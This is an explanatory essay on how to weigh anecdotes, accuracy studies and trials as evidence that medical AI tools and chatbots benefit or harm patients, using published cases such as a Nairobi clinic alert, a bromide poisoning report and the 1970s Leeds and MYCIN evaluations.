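# Anecdote and Systematic Evidence in Claims That AI Benefits Patients

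## What a claim of medical benefit says

Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine is mostly software that helps people find or manage disease. Researchers wrote diagnostic programs as early as the 1970s. From the 1990s radiologists used programs that mark suspicious spots on medical images, and clinicians now consult large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language. In each period developers, doctors and journalists have claimed that the software benefits patients.

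A benefit claim in the strict sense is a statement that a given tool, used by given people on given patients, improves a given outcome compared with a stated alternative. Headlines and company announcements tend to leave out about half of these details. The evidence offered for claims of benefit also varies widely. It may be an anecdote, meaning an account of one case told because it was striking, with no count of the cases that went otherwise. It may be a score on test cases or a study of doctors working with a tool. More rarely, it is a trial that followed patients and counted how many got better.

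In July 2026 the US public radio network NPR reported an unusually good anecdote in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. A four-month-old boy came to a clinic in Nairobi, Kenya, with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer (a health worker who is not a physician but sees patients alone), thought he had a cold. Then AI Consult, software that checks clinicians' notes in the background, displayed a yellow box on her computer with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect present from birth. A specialist confirmed the defect and started the boy on medication, and he may need surgery. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri told NPR. Penda Health, a network of Nairobi clinics, developed AI Consult on top of an OpenAI model.

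The story establishes that the alert appeared, that Njeri acted on it, and that a second clinician with more training confirmed what she had found. But its force comes from the claim that without the alert the child would have gone home. That is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened to the same patient without the tool, and nobody can observe it. Njeri knows her own habits and may well be right, but even if the child had gone home, a colleague might have caught the whoosh at a later visit, early enough for the same treatment. The story also leaves out the other babies. Fever by itself raises the heart rate, so this sort of alert will presumably go off for many infants with healthy hearts, and it will miss some infants with a defect. The story also ends before anyone knows how the boy fared.

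### The elements of a claim

The first step in turning the story into a testable claim is to identify the tool. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe two versions of AI Consult. In the first, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician leaves an important field in the record. It shows green for no concern, yellow for moderate concern and red for critical concern. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue but can ignore a yellow one, so the boy's diagnosis depended on Njeri choosing to look. Penda can also change the underlying model. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised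 trial of the second version and found no clear drop in treatment failures, but they enrolled their last patient in July 2025, apparently before the boy's visit. NPR does not report which model was running on the day Njeri saw him.

A claim of benefit also concerns particular users and patients. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. In *Primary care in Kenya* (2022), two Penda staff members, Korom and Kiptinness, argued that such clinics are the ideal place for decision support because well-resourced hospitals already perform so well that software has little left to improve. If they are right, neither a benefit in Nairobi nor a disappointing result in Boston predicts much about the other city.

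The comparison is the part that claims most often leave vague. AI Consult could be compared with a clinician working without software, or with the simpler system that Penda installed in 2019 and 2020, which used fixed decision trees to remind clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. A tool might be much better than no software but barely better than the old reminders. Korom and Kiptinness state the general requirement, known in the field as the fundamental theorem of medical informatics, that a clinician with a computer must produce a better outcome for the patient than the clinician alone. Testing the computer against the clinician doesn't show whether a tool meets that requirement.

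The last parts of a claim are the outcome and the size of the effect. "Better" can mean more complete notes, a correct diagnosis, a suitable prescription or a child's survival, and a claim about one of these does not cover the others.

The loose claim that AI diagnoses better than doctors is close to the headline of Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (April 2026). With the elements filled in, the claim is roughly that OpenAI's o1 model, working only from the text in the electronic records of 76 emergency patients at one Boston hospital, did better overall at naming the diagnosis than two experienced physicians at three points between arrival and admission. The hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers didn't affect their care. "Real-world" fairly describes the records, which were as messy as such records are. The claim still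 lacks an effect size because the news story doesn't include one.

The reported advantage of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system Microsoft announced in October 2026, varies with the doctors and cases used for comparison. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, called it more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. A Korean news report, Park (2026), in *Better than doctors*, put the advantage at up to 3.7 times. Both are correct. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 22% for generalists without reference materials and 36% for generalists with textbooks and web search. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%, a ratio of 1.7. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, had put an earlier version's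 rate of correct diagnosis at more than four times that of experienced physicians. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that those physicians could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The claim worth keeping is that MAI-DxO, working alone on 304 published cases of exceptional difficulty, was right in 83%, against 36% for generalists with textbooks and the web. Park adds an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases like these to specialists or teams, neither of which the comparison included.

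### Six levels of evidence

All of these numbers are about correct diagnoses. How far that is from a benefit to patients was a familiar problem in radiology long before LLMs. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, sorted studies of scanners and X-rays into six levels, from the quality of the picture to the value for society. van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, later adapted the scheme to AI software. It fits an alert for infant heart defects without much strain:

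| Level | What a study measures | For an alert about infants' hearts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Whether the software works reliably | The alert arrives in time, and the same notes produce the same alert |
| 2. Accuracy | How often the output matches a reference diagnosis | Infants with a defect set it off, and healthy ones do not |
| 3. Clinician's thinking | Whether the clinician's judgement changes | The clinical officer now suspects the heart |
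| 4. Treatment | Whether tests, referrals or drugs change | The infant sees a specialist and gets medication |
| 5. Patient outcome | Survival, illness, quality of life | More infants survive, or live with fewer symptoms |
| 6. Value to society | Costs set against health gained | The gain justifies the software and the needless referrals |

Measuring accuracy, at level 2, takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 infants, 10 have a heart defect. An alert with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would go off for 9 of those 10 and for 99 of the 990 healthy infants, so only 9 of its 108 alerts, or one in twelve, would be correct. When a condition is rare, even a test with high sensitivity and specificity can produce mostly false alarms, because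 healthy people far outnumber sick ones.

Fryback and Thornbury called success at each lower level "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for success higher up. In the example of the 1,000 infants, suppose clinical officers without the tool would have found 5 of the 10 defects, and the alert catches those 5 and 4 more. That is a large gain in accuracy. But perhaps the clinician opens the alert and listens to the heart in only 3 of the 4 extra infants, the parents of 2 of those reach a specialist, and treatment at that age makes a difference for 1. Infants lost at one step can't benefit from the later ones, and most steps lose some. Meanwhile, the 99 false alarms take up clinicians' time and send some healthy babies for tests.

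Real tests have failed at each of these steps. *Assessing the value of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Hyde and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial of PET scans in patients with lung cancer. The scans correctly identified people whose cancer had spread too far for surgery to help, but just as many patients had their chests opened, because surgeons still wanted to confirm the finding in their usual way. In another trial, a rapid laboratory test for viruses and bacteria did not speed up treatment because physicians preferred to wait for the slower bacterial result they trusted.

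A test can change treatment without any known benefit to the patient. Magnetic resonance imaging finds additional spots of breast cancer that conventional imaging misses, and surgeons often remove more tissue as a result. In 2012 Staub, Lord and colleagues pointed out in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* that nobody was sure whether the more extensive surgery improved women's health, while women with false positive scans had extra biopsies and sometimes an unnecessary mastectomy. Even a test that is 99% accurate may do nothing for the patient if no effective treatment exists, as *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* notes.

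The word "necessary" needs a qualification. Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues argue that a new test can help patients without being more accurate than the old one, because it may be safer or faster. Patients with ventilator-associated pneumonia whose doctors used a faster antibiotic-susceptibility test had their results 2.8 days earlier on average, and spent fewer days with fever and on the ventilator. I think the scheme still holds if level 2 means "accurate enough to act on" rather than "more accurate than before". An AI tool that is only as accurate as a doctor could therefore still be worth having if it is available when a doctor is not.

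Most published evidence is at the lower levels. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published studies of 173 AI products sold in Europe for reading medical images. By March 2023, 34% had no peer-reviewed study, down from 64% in the 2020 survey by van Leeuwen and colleagues, and 31% had at least one study at level 3 or above. The share of papers at the higher levels stayed at about a quarter. Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that accuracy may be sufficient evidence for software that only takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take. An alert meant to save infants needs more evidence than accuracy.

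### Measuring an effect

From level 3 upwards, a study has to show that the tool caused a change, so it needs a control group of similar patients who get the usual care over the same period. Penda's earlier reminder system shows why. Within 12 months of its introduction, adherence to guidelines in Penda's clinics rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. But Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, as Korom and colleagues acknowledge, so the before-and-after figures don't show how much of the rise was due to the reminders.

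A comparison with a control group can also mislead if the keenest clinicians are the ones who take up the tool, since their patients might have done better anyway. Randomisation addresses this by assigning the tool by chance. With enough participants, the two groups will have similar proportions of keen and reluctant clinicians, and will also be similar in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers can randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising clinicians or clinics makes sense when a clinician who used the tool for one patient would probably apply what they learned from it to the next.

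Suppose such a trial has 100 infants in each group, and two weeks later 10 are still ill in the group with the tool and 20 in the control group. The risk of still being ill is half as high with the tool, a risk ratio of 0.5. Researchers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of still being ill are 10 to 90 with the tool and 20 to 80 without it, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.44. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and one below 1 favours the tool when the outcome is bad. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when the outcome is rare, but it makes the effect look larger when the outcome is common, as it is here.

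Chance could have produced some of that gap. The 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from 0.20 to 1.01, so the data fit anything from a very large benefit to none. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this big if the tool had no effect. Here it is 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold below which researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant. With 1,000 infants in each group and the same proportions still ill, the odds ratio would again be 0.44, but the interval would narrow to 0.34 to 0.58 and the result would be clearly significant.

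A result that misses significance therefore doesn't show that a tool is useless, though Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues complain that readers of diagnostic trials too often take it that way. Diagnostic trials are especially prone to this misreading because they often need to be several orders of magnitude larger than trials of treatments. In a drug trial, everyone in one group takes the drug. In the imaginary clinic with 1,000 infants, the alert led to a specialist visit for two babies with a defect that the clinical officer would otherwise have missed, and treatment made a difference for only one of them. Nearly all the other infants would have had much the same care with or without the tool, so a trial has to detect a benefit to one infant in 1,000.

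## What a single case can show

A benefit that reaches one patient in 1,000 is hard to detect in a trial, but the patient who received it can describe it in a paragraph. Such accounts take several forms, which differ mainly in how much a reader can check. An anecdote may be just a post on a website. A testimonial is an anecdote in which a satisfied user vouches for a product, and the company that sells the product has often selected the testimonial. In a case report, clinicians publish one patient's history with laboratory values and scans that other clinicians can examine. A case series does this for several patients. It is much stronger evidence if it covers everyone a clinic treated over some period, because the clinicians then can't leave out the failures.

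A single-patient trial, or n-of-1 trial, compares treatments within one person's care. The patient switches back and forth between a treatment and its alternative in a random order. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), an NPR story about patients who use chatbots, describes a case that such a trial could test. Burt Rosen, an Oregon man with two kinds of cancer, was getting migraines and nausea after sleeping. A chatbot asked about his sleeping position and suggested two pillows instead of one, and the headaches went away. Migraines also come and go by themselves. To find out whether the pillow was responsible, Rosen could divide ten weeks into five pairs, toss a coin to decide which week of each pair gets the second pillow, and count his headaches. If the pillow made no difference, the two-pillow week would beat the other in all five pairs only about once in 32 such trials. Rosen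 has little reason to run the trial, since the headaches have gone and a pillow is cheap. The design wouldn't work for diagnostic software, because it needs a treatment whose effect wears off, and a patient can't go back to not knowing a diagnosis.

Most stories about AI and health include no such comparison. They usually lack a denominator, a count of everyone who used the tool in similar circumstances. The teller guesses what would have happened without the tool. If anything is independently confirmed, it tends to be the diagnosis, not what the chatbot wrote beforehand. Follow-up is short, and many stories, including the one about the infant in Nairobi, end soon after the diagnosis.

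### A hundred stories a month

Suppose people hold 10 million health consultations a month with a chatbot, and one in every 100,000 leads to a story that the chatbot saved a life. Readers will see 100 such stories a month, or about three a day. Suppose also that every one of them is true. The chatbot will have given some bad advice as well, for instance by reassuring someone with chest pain, but the number of people who die of bad advice has no effect on the number of stories:

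| Imaginary chatbot | Lives saved a month | Lives lost a month | Net effect | "It saved my life" stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful on balance | 100 | 10 | 90 saved | 100 |
| No effect on balance | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmful on balance | 100 | 300 | 200 lost | 100 |

The people who died can't post, and their families may never learn that they had asked a chatbot. The figure of 10 million is also modest. PYMNTS's *Reddit Post Reignites Debate Over AI’s Role in Medical Advice* cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which about one in six adults, or more than 40 million people in the United States, asked chatbots for health information at least once a month. According to Michigan Public, OpenAI puts the figure for ChatGPT at hundreds of millions of people a week.

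How much a story should change a reader's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing the story if the tool helps divided by the probability of hearing it if the tool does not. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Suppose a useless tool still produces one story per 100,000 consultations, from patients who would have got the right care anyway and credit the chatbot, while an excellent tool produces one per 1,000. After 10 million consultations, there will be about 100 stories about the useless tool and about 10,000 about the excellent one. A reader would almost certainly come across one story, or even five, in either case, so the ratio is about 1. The total number of stories would show which kind of tool it was, but nobody counts them.

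The same story is much stronger evidence when it comes from a small group. If a clinic tries the tool on 500 patients, the chance of at least one such story is about 0.5% if the tool is useless and 39% if it is excellent, a ratio of almost 80. This holds only if the listener would have heard from the clinic whatever happened there. If 1,000 such clinics try the tool and only those with a story call a journalist, a useless tool will still produce about five stories, because the group is now 500,000 patients.

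A story is better evidence that a tool helped a particular patient than that it helps patients in general. The details matter for judging the first claim.

### Three published stories

Bethany Crystal, who lives in New York, woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs. Michigan Public reports that she described them to ChatGPT, and its reply was that she needed immediate evaluation for a possible bleeding risk. Doctors eventually diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, an autoimmune disorder that can leave the blood with too few platelets to clot properly. Crystal says she might not have reached the emergency room in time if ChatGPT's reply had been less insistent.

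Her "may" is a weaker claim than the headline. The diagnosis confirms that the advice was sound. But red spots on the legs are hard to ignore, and over the next day or two she might have shown them to a friend, called a nurse or felt ill enough to go to the emergency room anyway. We also don't know how many people with harmless spots got the same urgent reply, and a chatbot that sent everyone with a rash to the emergency room would also have been right about Crystal.

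OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published Lauren Bannon's testimonial in *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026). In February 2024 her little fingers stopped bending properly in the mornings and at night. A specialist diagnosed a form of rheumatoid arthritis and prescribed medication, which she hesitated to take. By September she also had severe stomach pain. She asked ChatGPT what mimics rheumatoid arthritis, and it suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland, and a particular antibody test. Her clinician was reluctant to order the test because her other thyroid results were normal, but Bannon insisted, and her antibody level was about six times higher than normal. She saw an endocrinologist, a neck scan showed two lumps, and a biopsy found cancer with an aggressive mutation. Surgeons removed her thyroid, and she then had radioactive iodine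 treatment. Doctors are still monitoring her with scans.

A biopsy is among the strongest forms of independent confirmation in medicine, and Bannon's persistence clearly led to hers. ChatGPT suggested the antibody test, and the cancer was found two steps later. "Without it, the cancer would have spread," she says, and an untreated cancer with an aggressive mutation might well have. But it is unclear whether someone else would have found it, and when. She was still ill and seeing doctors, one of whom might have felt the lumps a month later, or not for years. OpenAI also does not report whether the treatment relieved her stiff fingers and stomach pain. If it didn't, something else was causing the symptoms that had sent her searching, and the test led to the diagnosis by luck. Bannon would have benefited just as much, but her case would be weak evidence that ChatGPT can explain symptoms that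 puzzle doctors.

The most widely shared story began as an anonymous post on Reddit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT helped identify a genetic MTHFR mutation* reports that a person with more than ten years of unexplained symptoms gave ChatGPT their laboratory values and medical history. ChatGPT pointed to a variant of MTHFR, a gene involved in processing the B vitamin folate, and to poor use of another B vitamin, B12. The user's doctor was surprised but agreed that this made sense. After a few months on supplements, the symptoms had mostly gone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared the post on X. Many other Reddit users responded with similar accounts, as one would expect, since people whose chatbot hadn't helped them had little to add to a thread about successes.

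The mutation that PYMNTS called rare affects 7 to 12% of the population, by the user's own figure. The Daily Dot's *My doctor was super shocked* reported that a consumer testing service, Function Health, had found the variant, specifically two copies of one called A1298C. ChatGPT only connected the variant with the symptoms, and geneticists have good reason to doubt that connection. Hickey, Curry and Toriello (2013), in *ACMG Practice Guideline*, written for the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, list two copies of A1298C among the results that appear unlikely to matter clinically. They advise doctors not to order MTHFR tests for patients with blood clots or repeated miscarriages. They note that people often wrongly blame the variants for medical problems, and ask geneticists to make sure that anyone who tests positive has had a proper evaluation of their symptoms.

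*Venous thromboembolism laboratory testing* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the college still does not recommend routine MTHFR testing for clotting disorders or pregnancy loss. The College of American Pathologists also advises against testing to assess heart disease risk. *MTHFR Gene Variant and Folic Acid Facts*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, finds too little evidence that A1298C alone significantly affects how the body handles folate. None of this guidance deals with a decade of unexplained symptoms, so it does not rule out the explanation, but it does make the explanation improbable to begin with.

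The test result adds little evidence that the variant caused the symptoms. The chance of finding the variant in this patient was 100% if it was the cause and 7 to 12% if it was not, which gives a likelihood ratio between 8 and 14. A doctor who thought before the test that the variant had a one in 1,000 chance of being the cause should now raise that to about one in 100. Broad test panels make coincidences more likely. If a panel covers 20 unrelated variants, each carried by 10% of people, 88% of those tested will have at least one, and a chatbot can write a plausible paragraph linking almost any of them to a long list of symptoms.

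The recovery may be real. The supplement could have corrected a B12 deficiency that the blood tests missed, or the symptoms could have faded on their own. After ten years of illness, it was reasonable to try a cheap vitamin. But the user has since deleted the post, so nobody can find out whether the improvement lasted, and a doctor who agrees with a patient's explanation has not tested it.

### When one case is enough

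Medicine relies on single cases more than its official ranking of evidence suggests. In *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, the epidemiologist Vandenbroucke (2001) argued that they serve a different purpose from trials because they can reveal what nobody was looking for. In 1999, observers recognised West Nile encephalitis in New York from a few patients and some crows. The drug sildenafil (Viagra) grew out of an unexpected side effect of a medicine for high blood pressure. In Vandenbroucke's terms, case reports are highly sensitive to novelty but less specific, so they will include false alarms. He cites a review of 47 anecdotal reports of suspected drug side effects, of which 35 (74%) were judged clearly correct after follow-up.

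That is a good record, and Vandenbroucke suggests a reason for it. From a review of workplace poisonings he draws a "rule of four": a doctor or agency will discover a hazard unaided only after seeing about four cases in a fairly short time, and only if exposure makes the illness at least four times as likely. Suspicions that arise under such conditions have a fair chance of being right. Clinicians who report surprising cases are also comparing them with the usual course of the illness, which serves as a control group. Vandenbroucke also describes a report that probably misled doctors. In 1888 Paul Ehrlich described the first known patient with aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. She was young and pregnant, and pregnancy stayed on the list of possible causes for about a century. Researchers then began to doubt the link because so few cases had been reported among all the women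 who had been pregnant since 1888. The 74% doesn't apply to testimonials about chatbots. It comes from published reports of harm, which journals had screened, and a patient with one illness and a few doctors to compare with has no usual course in mind.

Some cases need no comparison at all. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of drug reaction that one well-documented patient can establish:

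- Doctors find the drug itself in the damaged tissue, as when a kidney stone consists almost entirely of the diuretic triamterene.
- The injury has a place or pattern that only the drug explains, such as mouth ulcers from aspirin applied there.
- A physical test reproduces the reaction, for instance a skin patch with the drug under ultraviolet light, next to patches without the drug or the light.
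- The patient has an infection, and the germ matches one in the product.

For other reactions, doctors can strengthen a single case by giving the drug again, ideally alongside a placebo and without the patient knowing which is which. Even a definitive case doesn't show how often the reaction occurs, and Aronson and Hauben still want larger studies to measure that.

Their four kinds all concern harm. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary*, asked when a benefit is equally plain. In their favourite example, a child arrived at a clinic with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. At the nurse's suggestion the mother blew into the child's mouth while someone held the clear nostril shut, and the bead came out in less than ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, that is 720 periods of ten seconds without a cure. To avoid dividing by zero,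 Glasziou and colleagues count half a cure over those two hours, and the rate ratio is

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since a bead due to fall out at a random moment would have done so in that period only once in 720 times. Glasziou and colleagues suggest treating an effect as real when the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of a chance result is below 0.01. Hidden differences between treated and untreated patients can easily double a rate, as happened with hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where weaker evidence misled doctors until trials corrected the error. Such differences seldom change a rate tenfold, however. Glasziou and colleagues still expect the first report to overstate how well the technique works, because people write up successes. In the only case series they found, it worked in 15 of 19 children.

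The threshold is a matter of judgement. According to *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, lets reviewers consider raising their confidence in rigorous observational studies when risk changes twofold, and again when it changes fivefold. The argument has come up again over dostarlimab, an immune therapy. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses a trial in which all of the first 12 patients with one type of rectal cancer had a complete response, and none had relapsed or needed surgery.

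Most claims that a chatbot saved a life fall outside these conditions, because they are about something that did not happen. Glasziou and colleagues rank illnesses by how predictable they are without treatment, from stable problems such as a lodged bead to possible future events such as a stroke. The haemorrhage that Bethany Crystal avoided belongs at the unpredictable end.

The MTHFR story scores surprisingly well on their formula. They work out a ratio of 80 for a birthmark that stays the same for ten years and improves three months after laser treatment. Ten years of symptoms followed by recovery after three months on a supplement would also give 80. But the formula assumes a stable condition, and unexplained symptoms often come and go. People also look hardest for a remedy when they feel worst, which is often shortly before they would have felt better anyway. Even if the symptoms had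 been constant, the ratio would be evidence only that the supplement worked, not that the gene was the cause or that ChatGPT was the only adviser likely to suggest B12.

A single case could establish some claims about AI. Suppose software decodes the brain signals of a paralysed woman who has not spoken for years, allowing her to produce sentences, and she falls silent whenever someone switches it off. We could credit the software with her speech without a control group. It would be harder to establish whether the software made her less lonely. Glasziou and colleagues make the same distinction for hearing aids, whose effect on hearing is obvious but whose effect on social life takes a randomised trial to measure.

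A long-missed diagnosis could also qualify, given better records than a Reddit post. The patient would need years of medical letters describing an unchanging symptom, and a dated transcript in which the chatbot named a specific disease before anyone had tested for it. A test with very few false positives would have to confirm the disease, and the symptom would have to clear up promptly on treatment. That would be convincing evidence that the suggestion led to this patient's recovery. It would also show that the tool can do this, but not how often it does or how many wrong suggestions it makes. Gil Spencer, chief technology officer of the AI company WitnessAI, told PYMNTS of a case that meets some of these conditions. Radiologists' readings of his injured knee were inconclusive. ChatGPT identified a major tear in the meniscus and an intact ligament on the scans, and his surgeon later agreed.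 The surgeon's agreement is good confirmation, but the surgeon would presumably have found the tear without ChatGPT.

Alerts, triage advice and screening tools can't meet these conditions. They work mostly by preventing events that might never have occurred, and a single patient's case can't show that kind of benefit.

### Stories of harm

The best-known published case of harm from a chatbot's health advice provides much stronger evidence that the patient had bromide poisoning than that the chatbot contributed to it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His blood chloride appeared high, but other results did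 not fit, and the doctors suspected bromide, which the usual laboratory test can mistake for chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Once he had improved, he said that he had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he said, he had spent three months using sodium bromide that he bought online.

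Bromide almost certainly poisoned the patient. Bromide poisoning is well described and may have accounted for up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. The laboratory measured the bromide directly, and his psychosis receded over three weeks of treatment. He was also taking an antipsychotic drug, but he came off it before going home and was still stable two weeks later. The laboratory result is the sort of evidence that Aronson and Hauben ask for, a physical measurement that ties the substance to the illness.

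The link between the chatbot and the bromide is weaker. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation. The man recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, which they think probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. That answer makes the man's account believable. It is uncertain whether he would have found bromide without ChatGPT, just as it is uncertain whether Bannon's doctors would have found her cancer. He was already running an experiment on himself, and a web search might have led him to the same salt or put him off.

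Retellings of the case dropped the uncertainty, much as they did with the MTHFR story. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the patient swap table salt for sodium bromide, and doesn't mention that the transcript is missing. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises a New York Post headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a less dramatic article.

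In other harm stories, even the illness is open to interpretation. In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a case of psychosis that arose during chatbot use, and caution that it is unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or a worsening of existing illness. Someone who is becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot all night, in which case the conversations would be a symptom. The physician Robert Wachter told Michigan Public about a patient whom AI had advised to try the antiparasitic drug ivermectin for testicular cancer. He thought the drug would probably do no harm, but that missing treatment for a curable cancer would.

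Across the same 10 million consultations, a chatbot that does far more good than harm will still produce some terrible stories, so one such story has a likelihood ratio near 1 for the claim that the chatbot does more harm than good. Selection also distorts which harms become known. Bromide poisoning is rare enough to interest a journal, but a man who stays home with chest pain because a chatbot reassured him looks like any other patient who sought care late for a heart attack, unless somebody asks what he had read. Nissen and Wynn (2014), in a review of case reports, list distraction by the unusual among their drawbacks.

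A single harm can justify action where a single success would not, because a warning imposes so little burden. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *L* the harm a warning would prevent if it is, and *B* the burden of giving the warning. The warning is worth giving when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. If *L* is 100 times *B*, any probability above 1% is enough. Estimating how often the hazard occurs can wait, provided that even a cautious guess at *L* is large.

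The European Medicines Agency (EMA) defines a safety signal in *Signal management* as information about an event that a medicine may have caused and that needs investigation, and stresses that a signal is not proof of cause. It also keeps a list of serious events that are often due to medicines, and reviewers give reports of these special attention regardless of the statistics. Under the definition in an earlier version of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, a signal can come from one source and concern a beneficial effect as well as a harmful one, so a striking recovery can be a good reason to start a study.

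Regulators have gone beyond warnings and withdrawn drugs on the basis of case reports. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best evidence available for 330 of the withdrawals (71%). The share was lower for newer drugs, at 9 of 26 among those launched from 2000 to 2008. Some of the 462 withdrawals may have been mistakes. In particular, 179 of the products were each withdrawn in only one country, so either patients elsewhere kept taking dangerous drugs or patients in that country lost useful ones.

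A simple response to the bromide case is for chatbots to warn about toxicity whenever someone asks what can replace chloride. Developers could add this warning without knowing whether one user or a thousand had tried bromide, and they should test whether the models that have since replaced the version the man used still need it. Barring chatbots from answering health questions would be a far more drastic response. It would also take away whatever good advice people like Crystal and Bannon received, so a regulator would need to know how often chatbots help and harm patients to justify it.

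## Accuracy on test cases, from 1972 to 2026

An accuracy study includes a count of all the cases, which stories of help and harm lack. Researchers run a tool on a set of cases and compare each answer with a reference diagnosis, the best available account of what the patient had. They do not follow the care that patients then receive, so the study provides evidence only at level 2, diagnostic accuracy, of Fryback and Thornbury's six levels. Its result also depends heavily on how the researchers chose the cases, who judged the answers, and which doctors the tool was compared with.

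### Two programs from the 1970s

One of the earliest accuracy studies is still among the best designed. In 1971 a surgical team at the General Infirmary in Leeds, England, tested a program for patients with sudden abdominal pain. The program used Bayes' theorem to turn a patient's symptoms and signs into a probability for each of seven common diagnoses. Over 11 months the team tried to include every emergency patient admitted to their unit with pain that had begun within the past week, and they included 304. They entered what the registrar, a surgeon in mid-training, found on first seeing each patient. They withheld the program's output from the surgeons so that it couldn't affect treatment. In most cases they checked the output against what the surgeons later found at operation.

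The program's most probable diagnosis was correct for 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician who saw each patient was correct for 242, or 79.6%, despite often arriving hours later, when the signs had become clearer. Much of the gap came from mistaken diagnoses of appendicitis. About half the patients had "non-specific" pain, for which nobody ever found a cause. The senior clinicians wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 27 of these patients, and the program did so in 6. The program also recognised 84 of the 85 patients who did have appendicitis. The surgeons carried out about twenty operations that found nothing wrong, and they kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for more than eight hours. The Leeds team calculated that following the program strictly would have led to six needless operations and no delays. But no surgeon had seen the output, so the study couldn't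 show whether surgeons would follow it. Other hospitals later ran studies in which doctors were given the output.

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Doctors who suspect meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, often have to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the germ, and no later operation will show which choice was best. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore used other specialists as judges. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and eight people prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people were five Stanford specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical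 student, who could use any textbook and take as long as they liked. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, shuffled the ten prescriptions for each case and sent them to eight meningitis experts at other institutions, who did not know that a computer had produced some of them.

The eight experts rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN's choices would also have covered the responsible germ in all ten cases, as would those of three of the specialists. But it only narrowly beat the best specialist, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 to the specialist's 50. The ratings also measured agreement with the experts as much as skill. In one case MYCIN chose penicillin alone, as did four of the experts, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked the prescription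 unacceptable. With experts disagreeing like this, no prescriber could have scored close to 100%.

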